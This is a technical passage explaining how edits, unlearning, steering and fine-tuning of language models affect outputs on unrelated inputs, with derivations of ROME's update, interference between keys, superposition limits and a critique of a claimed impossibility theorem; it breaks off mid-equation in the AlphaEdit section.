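# Can a Language Model's Behavior Be Changed on Some Inputs and Left Unchanged on All Others?

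## What does it mean for a change to a model to leave other inputs unaffected?

A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Developers often change a model after its main training, for example so that it names a new prime minister or stops reproducing somebody's medical details. They rarely want its behavior on other inputs to change. Researchers often call such changes "targeted" or "surgical". How strong a claim that is depends on which other inputs are considered and how closely the new outputs must match the old ones.

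### The model as a function

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. For example, GPT models reliably predict "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). To produce a longer answer, software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

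The output also depends on the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. A common notation for the model is $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the text and $\theta$ is all the weights.

Llama 3 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, gives an idea of the sizes involved. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 32 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The layers revise that vector one after another:

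$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. The term $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. In Llama 3 8B, the block expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a second matrix, the down-projection, to reduce the result to 4,096 numbers. That matrix has about 59 million weights, and several fact-editing methods change only those weights. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token distribution from the final token's vector.

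The intermediate vectors a model computes as it processes a text are its *activations*. Unlike the weights, they differ from text to text. The running vector $h$, which passes from layer to layer, is the *residual stream*.

### Four kinds of intervention

**Fact editing** changes a single association. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami. An edit replaces the object. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, does this by adding a small correction to one down-projection matrix, calculated to make the matrix produce a new output for the subject's name. The edit should change only the answers to questions about that fact, however they are worded, but the model uses the altered matrix to process every text it receives.

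**Unlearning** removes a body of knowledge from a model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard set-up, in which the *forget set* is the training data whose influence should be removed and the *retain set* is the rest. Retraining from scratch on the retain set achieves the goal by definition, but it takes a lot of compute, so most methods adjust the existing weights. They minimize the sum of a loss that rewards forgetting and a loss that penalizes damage on retained data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives matching the retrained model as the traditional objective, but for language models it states the goal as dropping the unwanted content "while preserving all other content". Only the second goal takes the original model as its reference, and a retrained model would differ a little from the original on all sorts of inputs because it saw different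 data.

**Steering** changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In the common method, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other to get the steering vector $v$. The software then replaces each activation $x$ at a chosen layer with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds the vector at layer 40 and at every token position. The vector is the same for every input, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the layers that follow, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out.

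**Fine-tuning** continues training on a smaller set of examples. Each step adjusts the weights to make the desired next token more probable. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that the usual objective, cross-entropy, does not preserve the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Training can satisfy it either by raising the desired token's score or by lowering the scores of all the others. Fine-tuning overlaps with the other categories because people also use it to edit facts and to unlearn. LocFT-BF, for example, is an editing method that fine-tunes only the down-projection of a single layer.

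### Exact, average and benchmark locality

Inputs on which the output should change are *in scope*, and all others are *out of scope*. Locality is the degree to which the outputs on out-of-scope inputs stay the same. Claims of locality come in at least three strengths.

The strictest definition is exact equality: $f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every out-of-scope $x$, where $\theta_e$ stands for the weights after the change. For Llama 3 8B, this means that all 128,000 probabilities agree on every text outside the scope. Nobody can test all those texts, so exact equality has to follow from how the intervention works. Even checking one text takes some care, because an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that this can happen when the batch size changes or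 when the model runs across a different number of processors. It happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the sum.

A weaker claim tolerates small differences and averages them. The best-known version comes from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, who introduced MEND, a method that trains small auxiliary networks to turn a fine-tuning gradient into an edit. They call an editor local if this quantity is small:

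$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{loc}} \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence compares the two next-token distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it is the sum over all tokens $v$ of $p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over inputs drawn from a dataset $D$. In MEND, these inputs are random samples unrelated to the edit.

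How well this definition works depends on $D$. If an edit changes the model's output on one input in 10,000 by a divergence of 5, which is enormous, the average rises by just 0.0005. The order of the two distributions also matters, because the formula weights each token by its probability under the original model. A token to which that model gave almost no probability can therefore rise to 5 percent while adding only about 0.05 to the divergence.

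The weakest claim, and the easiest to check, is that benchmark scores have not changed. Mitchell and colleagues measured locality this way in their experiments, using "drawdown", which is the loss of accuracy, or the rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), on the rest of the dataset.

A made-up example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose an edit should not affect a model's behavior on four yes-or-no questions, and the model puts all its probability on "yes" and "no".

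| Question | Probability of the correct answer, before → after | Graded before → after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 → 0.45 | right → wrong | 0.020 |
| B | 0.45 → 0.55 | wrong → right | 0.020 |
| C | 0.90 → 0.80 | right → right | 0.037 |
| D | 0.20 → 0.20 | wrong → wrong | 0 |

The model scores 50 percent both before and after the edit, and the average divergence is small, at 0.019. But half of the answers have reversed, and the output probabilities are exactly the same only for question D. The largest divergence is on question C, where the answer stayed the same.

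Real models show the same pattern. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and ideally changes nothing else. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because the models tended to choose wrong answers by smaller margins, so those answers changed more often, and a fair share of them changed to the correct option. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama2-70b chat's favorite option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

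Those were 2023-era models, but newer ones behave similarly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 8B with its successor Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times to separate real changes from sampling noise. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. This is evidence that overall scores can hide changes on individual questions. It is not evidence of a failed edit, because a version update isn't expected to preserve all of a model's behavior.

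General benchmarks may not reveal an edit's side effects. Jeong and colleagues used LocFT-BF to write 3,000 facts into Llama3-8B-Instruct. The model's average score over five general benchmarks went from 62.11 to 62.10, but on questions unrelated to the edits, only 51 percent of its predicted tokens matched those of the unedited model.

KL divergence is never negative, so measuring it avoids this cancellation. But a method that halves the average KL has probably not halved the number of changed decisions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of changed token choices grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. Compared with ordinary quantization, training a model with quantization in mind cut the divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value, but cut the share of changed choices only to between 0.55 and 0.77.

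### Someone has to draw the boundary

All of these claims depend on a distinction between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs, which the edit itself does not define. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. In the paper's example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister. A rephrased question is clearly in scope. So is "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM", although answering it correctly takes a step of reasoning from the edit. Other inputs look related but are out of scope. If the edit concerns the type of one navy ship, the answer to a question about another ship's type should stay the same.

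They concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they specify it by example, with one collection of inputs that should change and another that should not. In practice, whoever builds the dataset decides which inputs should change. Some of those decisions are contentious. Cohen and colleagues argue that if Messi moves to a new team, the model's answer about which country he lives in may have to change as well.

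Locality also requires a model's answers to other inputs to stay the same, even when those answers are wrong. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a small question-answering model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model began to name him as vice president too. Its earlier answer about the vice president was also wrong, so accuracy did not fall, but the change is still a side effect.

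In unlearning, it is harder to specify what should stay unchanged, because the material to keep is everything else the model knows. Peleg, Singh and colleagues argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) that the retain set in effect defines the forget set. One of their test topics is the Challenger disaster of 1986. In their dataset, the knowledge to keep includes the date of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the Pacific, which shares only its name with the shuttle. A developer who listed only the facts to forget would have left both cases undecided.

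### Why generalization and locality pull against each other

An edit that worked only for the exact sentence used to make it would be perfectly local but nearly useless, so researchers score edits on three properties. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to measure them. Each edit in it replaces the correct object of a fact with a false one. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one for the original prompt. *Generalization* is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. *Specificity* is measured on prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is still correct, and is the share where the old object stays more probable than the new one. Specificity tests locality only on a sample of prompts, and it is rather forgiving because a probability can change a lot before the order of the two objects reverses.

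"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) reports a tradeoff between making an edit carry over to paraphrases and leaving neighboring subjects unaffected. After plain fine-tuning on one fact at a time, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, favored the new fact on 88 percent of paraphrased prompts. But it favored the correct fact on only 40 percent of prompts about neighboring subjects, compared with 78 percent before editing. Limiting how far each weight could move raised the score on neighboring subjects to 70 percent but lowered the score on paraphrases to 49 percent. Some of the other editing methods tested, when used to make the model say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, also made it describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

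The tension between generalization and locality resembles the one between recall and precision in any classifier that cannot tell two groups apart perfectly, a comparison drawn in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025). If an editing method cannot distinguish paraphrases from near neighbors, applying an edit more widely catches more of both. *SAKE* (2025) applies an edit only to inputs sufficiently close to it, and raising its distance threshold improves generalization but lowers specificity. Jeong and colleagues instead adjust the probability at which training on a new fact stops. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, after 3,000 CounterFact edits, a threshold of 0.85 gave 47 percent generalization and 45 percent locality, while a threshold of practically 1 gave 62 percent and 19 percent.

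Adjusting a setting within a single method trades generalization against locality, but a better method can improve both. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same authors' objective scored higher than LocFT-BF on generalization (68 percent to 55 percent) and locality (29 percent to 8 percent). ROME also outscored plain fine-tuning on both in 2022.

It may still be impossible for an edit to be both perfectly local and perfectly general. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem to this effect for models that pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The proof assumes that the features point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the paper acknowledges that the theorem might not apply to models trained to keep features apart. The paper's advice to stop editing Llama-2 7B after about 13 edits looks too pessimistic given newer results on models of similar size. After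 3,000 edits from a question-answering dataset, the method of Jeong and colleagues kept both generalization and locality near 87 percent in Llama3-8B-Instruct. Those scores are well short of perfect, so they do not contradict the theorem.

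## Why does changing weights for one input alter others?

A language model runs every text through the same weight matrices, so changing one matrix can affect the output for any input. If two inputs produce similar vectors at that matrix, a change made for one also changes the result for the other. For a single matrix, a short calculation gives the exact size of this second change.

### A weight matrix as a memory

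The vector that enters an MLP block's down-projection matrix $W$ is called the *key*, $k$. The matrix turns it into a *value*, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, a model of storage that dates from 1972. In this model, one matrix stores many key-value pairs, and multiplying the matrix by a key retrieves its value.

They looked for facts there because of an experiment. They added noise to the name of a subject, which lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones raised it again. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs, up to 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

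ROME therefore writes a new key-value pair into a middle layer. The key is the average of the vectors that the subject's last token produces when the subject follows each of 50 short random texts. The value is a vector found by searching for one that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. During the search, a penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still describes it as a tower.

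### Deriving the ROME update

What remains is to put the new pair into $W$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the solution as follows. Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. Suppose $W$ is the matrix that minimizes the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

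$$W K K^T = V K^T.$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should minimize the same error, but it must also return the new value $v_e$ for the edited key $k_e$, so $W'k_e = v_e$. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term for this constraint:

$$W' K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_e^T.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a vector that is still unknown. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)KK^T = \Lambda k_e^T$. Now write $C = KK^T$. If $C$ has an inverse, then

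$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_e)^T.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_e$ and using $W'k_e = v_e$ gives the missing vector:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_e}.$$

The update is a column vector times a row vector. The row determines how strongly each incoming key triggers the change, and the column is what the change adds to the output. $C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys (computed without subtracting the mean), which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text.

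The first equation holds automatically if $V$ stands for the values $W$ now returns for the keys in $K$, even though nobody trains a language model by fitting $W$ to a list of pairs. The ROME update is then the change to $W$ that achieves the edit with the smallest total squared change in those values.

### How far another value moves

Let $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ be the shift that the edit makes in its own value. For any other key $k_j$, the value moves by

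$$(W' - W)k_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_j}{(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_e}.$$

The other value moves in the same direction as the edited one, by a fraction $p$ of the distance (or in the opposite direction if $p$ is negative). Hu and colleagues explain $p$ through *whitening*, which multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$ so that the keys have the same spread in all directions. The numerator of $p$ is the dot product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator is the squared length of the whitened $k_e$. So $p$ is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening.

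Suppose each key has two numbers and $C$ is the identity matrix, so whitening leaves the keys unchanged. If the edited key is $k_e = (1, 0)$ and the other key is $k_j = (0.2, 0.98)$, then $p = 0.2$, and the value for $k_j$ changes by a fifth as much as the value for $k_e$.

With a different $C$, the same two keys need not interfere. If $C$ is computed from only these two keys, the row of the update becomes $(1, -0.204)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Its product with $k_e$ is still 1, but its product with $k_j$ is $0.2 - 0.204 \times 0.98 \approx 0$. The two keys overlap as much as before, but the space has enough dimensions for the row to be orthogonal to $k_j$.

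Overlap also makes an edit useful. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) studies memories whose keys come from text encoders, where related facts have correlated keys by design. It attributes both generalization to paraphrases and crosstalk between associations to this correlation. In ROME, the key varies with the words before the subject's name, so an edit works in a new context only because the new key has a large $p$ with the averaged key.

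The words after the name do not affect the key, because each token takes in information only from earlier tokens. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore produce the same key, and both receive the whole edit. If the model still gives the same opening year, it is because of the choice of $v_e$ and how later layers process it.

### How much keys overlap in trained models

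Hu and colleagues computed the overlap $p$ between 128 facts from CounterFact in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama2-13B, including Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. They took each key at the last token of the subject's name. In every layer of every model, some pairs of different facts had nonzero overlap. Most overlaps and their average were close to zero, but a few overlaps were large. In Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

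They summarized each distribution by its kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to the center and a few are far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. They took this to mean that overlap is weaker in larger models and earlier layers. Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of overlap, since doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged. But their lists of the most strongly overlapping facts also support the conclusion that overlap is weaker in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest overlap was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

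The largest overlaps in those lists are odder. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts have an overlap of 1.00, and the next-largest value is 0.13. The pairs include facts about Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. The paper attributes these overlaps to the facts being closely related, and predicts that editing this layer to make Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky.

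The prediction follows from the formula, but the overlap in these examples probably comes more from spelling than from meaning. In all seven pairs, the two names have the same ending, and one pair is the University of Washington twice. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP block of each layer in parallel. The first MLP block therefore receives information only about the current token, so two names that end in the same token produce the same key there, whatever they refer to. GPT-2 Large has a similar pair further down its list, Honda S2000 and Windows 2000, with an overlap of 0.41. These first-layer examples are weak evidence about the middle layers, where ROME makes its edits and where keys reflect more of the context.

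### Do the effects of many edits add up?

After $n$ edits, the total shift in the value of an unrelated key $k_j$ is a sum with one term per edit:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i.$$

Suppose there are 100 edits of equal size and each overlap has a size of 0.02. If all the terms have the same sign, the total is $100 \times 0.02 = 2$, or twice the size of an edit. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical total is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.02 = 0.2$, which is ten times smaller.

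When keys are not orthogonal, interference from successive edits adds up, but it grows linearly only if the terms share a direction. The formula given by Hu and colleagues therefore does not support their claim that interference "will accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". Their measurements suggest slower growth, because the overlaps average zero and would mostly cancel if their signs were independent from edit to edit. A few large overlaps could still outweigh many small ones, since one edit with $p = 1$ moves a value as far as 50 aligned edits with $p = 0.02$. When they ran ROME repeatedly on GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. This confirms that interference does damage, but it does not show that the growth is linear, because other growth rates could produce a similar decline.

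Successive edits are not always independent, however. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) expands the squared size of the accumulated shift for facts that were themselves edited. Each pair of edits contributes how strongly the fact's key triggers both edits, multiplied by how far the two shifts agree in direction. In the example with 100 edits, the terms for single edits sum to $100 \times 0.0004 = 0.04$. If all the shifts agree, the 9,900 cross terms add 3.96, and the accumulated shift has size $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If the signs are random, the cross terms roughly cancel, and the size is about $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$.

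Cao and colleagues then compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL and Llama3-8B. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers. AlphaEdit confines edits to directions in which protected keys have little component. Key overlaps were much smaller with AlphaEdit, but its edits still began to fail as their number grew. They attribute the remaining interference to agreement between the shifts. In their experiments, the success rate fell slowly at first, then sharply once interference passed a threshold.

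*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence of such agreement from ten successive edits made with MEND to BLIP2-OPT, a model that takes images as well as text. The weight updates mostly pointed in similar directions, increasingly so toward the end, and later edits kept changing the same small set of weights. This was a short run with one method on one model, but it is enough to show that the signs can't be assumed to be random in general.

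Growth can also be faster than linear, because the edits themselves can get bigger. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that, for the basic update with $C$ set to the identity,

$$\|W'\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v_e\|^2 - \|Wk_e\|^2}{\|k_e\|^2}.$$

Whenever the new value is longer than the old one, the matrix grows. A larger matrix also makes the editing method produce longer new values, so the growth compounds. During MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J, the edited matrix grew roughly exponentially. Rescaling every new value to a length typical of the unedited model multiplied the number of usable edits by more than four on average, but it didn't remove interference. After a long series of CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, specificity was 60 percent with rescaling and 49 percent with plain MEMIT, compared with 90 percent before any edits.

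Damage to other inputs does not grow with the number of edits in the same way across published results. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's locality score on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J fell to zero within 25 edits, while MEMIT's stayed perfect on GPT-J at every checkpoint. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to a model that generates text by a different process, and locality fell from 100 percent after one edit to about 67 percent after ten, then recovered to about 73 percent after 100. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers another explanation for the eventual breakdown, which is that accumulated edits corrupt the dominant singular directions of a weight matrix (the input-output patterns it transmits most strongly), and general abilities depend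 on those. This could happen even if no two facts overlapped much.

### Why no choice of update protects every key

No update rule can avoid interference altogether if the keys that need protection *span* the space, meaning that every possible key is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a weight change $\Delta W$ has no effect on any protected key. Multiplying a weighted sum by $\Delta W$ is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results, so $\Delta W$ has no effect on any weighted sum of protected keys either. The edited key $k_e$ is such a sum, so the change has no effect on it and the edit fails.

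Three keys in two dimensions are enough to show this. The first two are again $k_e = (1,0)$ and $k_j = (0.2, 0.98)$, and the third is $(0,1)$. The update in each row of the table makes the full edit at $k_e$, and the last two columns give the fraction of that edit that reaches each of the other two keys.

| Row of the update | Effect on $k_e$ | Effect on $(0.2, 0.98)$ | Effect on $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
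| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $(1, -0.204)$ | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $(1, -0.10)$, the ROME solution | 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

An update can spare either of the other keys, but not both. ROME splits the disturbance between them, which halves the sum of squares.

The ROME formula uses the inverse of $C$, which exists exactly when the keys used to compute $C$ span the space. The formula therefore applies only when any change to the weights must alter the output for at least one of those keys. In Llama 3 8B, each key has 14,336 numbers, and the model can produce a different key for each token in each context, so there are far more keys than dimensions. The keys may still have only small components in some directions.

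The unavoidable disturbance also has a minimum size. Suppose there are $n$ keys in $d$ dimensions, including $k_e$, and let $h = k_e^T C^{-1} k_e$. The ROME update minimizes the sum of squared disturbances to all the other keys, and that minimum is $(1/h - 1)\|\delta\|^2$. The values of $h$ for all $n$ keys add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$. Averaged over the choice of which key to edit, the sum is therefore at least $(n/d - 1)\|\delta\|^2$. Abdulla and colleagues derive an equivalent limit for their memories. If the mean squared crosstalk is to stay below $\varepsilon^2$, the memory can hold at most $d(1 + \varepsilon^2)$ associations, whatever encoder produces the keys.

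Researchers usually call this crowding *superposition*, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents by a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small trained networks do this when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present in any one input. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. When few features are present at once, the overlaps seldom matter for reading the network's activations. But an edit to the weights stays in place for every input, eventually including those on which the overlaps do matter.

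### The impossibility theorem and its proof

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, turns this idea into a "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility" theorem. It considers $n$ features with keys $w_1, \dots, w_n$ in $d$ dimensions, and calls $\alpha = n/d$ the superposition ratio. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than 1, that no two keys have a dot product larger in size than $c/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$, and that the squared dot products of any one key with all the others sum to at most $c^2\alpha$. Its conclusion is that any change $\Delta W$ that moves the value of feature $i$ fully from $v_i$ to $v_i'$ must disturb the other features by an average of at least

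$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|v_i' - v_i\|\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

The proof starts from the simplest update, which shifts each other value in proportion to its key's overlap with $w_i$. The typical overlap is assumed to be about $c/\sqrt{d}$. A correction that leaves feature $i$ alone cannot cancel all of these shifts, because there are $n-1$ of them and only $d-1$ free numbers in each row of the matrix. A fraction of about $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the features must therefore remain disturbed.

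As stated, the theorem is false. Its assumptions limit how large the overlaps can be, but the proof works only if they are at least a certain size. Four keys in three dimensions give a counterexample. The edited key is $(0,0,1)$, and the other three lie in the horizontal plane, 120 degrees apart. All overlaps are 0 or 0.5 in size, which satisfies the assumptions with the thesis's own constant, $c = 1.10$. The theorem gives a minimum average disturbance of 16 percent of the edit, but the update with row $(0,0,1)$ makes the full edit and leaves the other three values unchanged. The counting step also fails here, because a system with more equations than unknowns can have an exact solution, and in this case no correction is needed.

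The argument in the previous section does prove a weaker statement, that the disturbance can't be zero for every choice of edited feature when $n$ is larger than $d$. The thesis estimates $\alpha = 2.1$ for Llama-2 7B and sets $d = 4{,}096$. With those values, the minimum root-mean-square disturbance, averaged over all choices of edited feature and all other features, is about 1.1 percent of an edit. The theorem's formula gives 0.9 percent, so the formula is about right for a typical feature but is not a lower bound for each one.

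The thesis also derives a budget for the number of edits before the total disturbance exceeds a tolerance $\tau$:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average size of an edit. With $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the formula gives 12.8 edits for Llama-2 7B. It adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. But the proof treats the edits as independent, with the variance of the total disturbance growing in proportion to their number, which would make its typical size grow with the square root of that number. With the same disturbance per edit, this would allow about 163 edits. The choice of $d = 4{,}096$ is also questionable, because that is the width of the residual stream, while ROME's keys in this model have 11,008 numbers.

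The thesis tested the budget by checking whether edited models could still answer 5,000 trivia questions. With ROME on Llama-2 7B, retention fell from 99 percent after one edit to 91 percent after 10, 74 percent after 25 and 58 percent after 50. Retention dropped by about one point per edit at first, so the damage did grow almost linearly in this experiment. The match with the predicted budget of 13 edits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the author set $\tau$ using retention on the same kind of questions, and changing $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.15 moves the budget from 6 to 19. For MEMIT, the formula predicts a budget of about 38 edits. The thesis states in its text that retention stayed above 90 percent until about 25 edits, but its results list 84 percent at that point.

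Guo presents the budget as a guideline for expected disturbance and notes that a particular series of edits may exceed it without harm or fail before reaching it. The thesis does not establish whether the limit would be tighter or looser if features interacted nonlinearly, as they do in real models.

### What the linear calculation leaves out

For an edit to a single layer, the formula for $p$ is exact for any text, because the keys in that layer depend only on earlier layers, which the edit doesn't change. An edit to several layers is harder to analyze, because the change in one layer alters the keys in the next. In both cases, the formula describes only the shift in the edited matrix's output, which then passes through normalization, attention and further MLP blocks before it affects the model's output.

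Those later steps can suppress a small shift. For example, a unit that responds only above some threshold doesn't respond to a disturbance that stays below it. Shi and colleagues discuss a case in which two sparse features share a single dimension. No linear readout can account for more than half of the variation in each feature, but a readout with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can recover both almost perfectly as the features become rarer. Models can therefore tolerate a good deal of overlap that looks harmful in a linear calculation.

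Editing one layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Liu and colleagues recorded activations in the edited layer for 1,000 factual prompts outside the edits. Under plain MEMIT, the activations moved away from their original region and spread out, and they drifted much further between 100 and 500 edits than in the first 100. Liu and colleagues argue that later layers then receive inputs unlike any from training, which could explain why a model breaks down broadly instead of losing facts one at a time.

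Even a shift that reaches the output may not change the top answer if that answer led the runner-up by a wide enough margin. Features that a network represents strongly may likewise be harder to disrupt. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks with known features, while replaying some old examples. Weakly represented features that overlapped heavily with others faded fastest, while strongly represented features often survived similar overlap. These were toy networks under continued training, so the result is only tentative evidence about edits to language models.

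The spanning argument depends on the change being linear in the key. A weight update changes the output for each key in proportion to the key's overlap with the update. A gate that is exactly zero outside a chosen region is not linear, so it can leave the outputs for other keys unchanged even when those keys span the whole space.

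## Does restricting an edit to unused directions protect everything else?

If the keys that need protection span the whole space, every edit changes the value for at least one of them. But keys have much larger components in some directions than in others, so an edit restricted to the directions where those components are small might change protected values very little. AlphaEdit, the best-known method built on this idea, has a proof that protected values do not change at all. The proof is correct, but trained models rarely meet its main condition.

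### From a penalty to a constraint

AlphaEdit is a modification of MEMIT, which writes many facts into a model at once. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $V_1$ the values they should return. $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values to preserve. In each layer it edits, MEMIT uses the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

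The first term is small when the layer returns the new values. The second penalizes changes to the old ones, and because $WK_0 = V_0$ before the edit, it equals $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^T\left(\lambda K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects the old values better but stores the new facts less accurately.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the penalty with a constraint. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so they estimated $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as users of MEMIT do. They computed the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$, which are perpendicular directions. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how far the keys in $K_0$ extend along it, and the directions with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. The matrix $\hat U$ has those zero-eigenvalue directions as its columns,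 and the projector $P = \hat U\hat U^T$ removes the part of any vector that lies outside the null space. AlphaEdit applies only updates of the form $\Delta P$.

The proof is short. If $u$ has eigenvalue zero, then $\|K_0^Tu\|^2 = u^TK_0K_0^Tu = 0$, so $u$ is perpendicular to every key in $K_0$. Since $P$ consists entirely of such directions, $PK_0 = 0$, and therefore

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0 = V_0.$$

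With the old values safe, the penalty on them can go. What remains is to minimize

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2,$$

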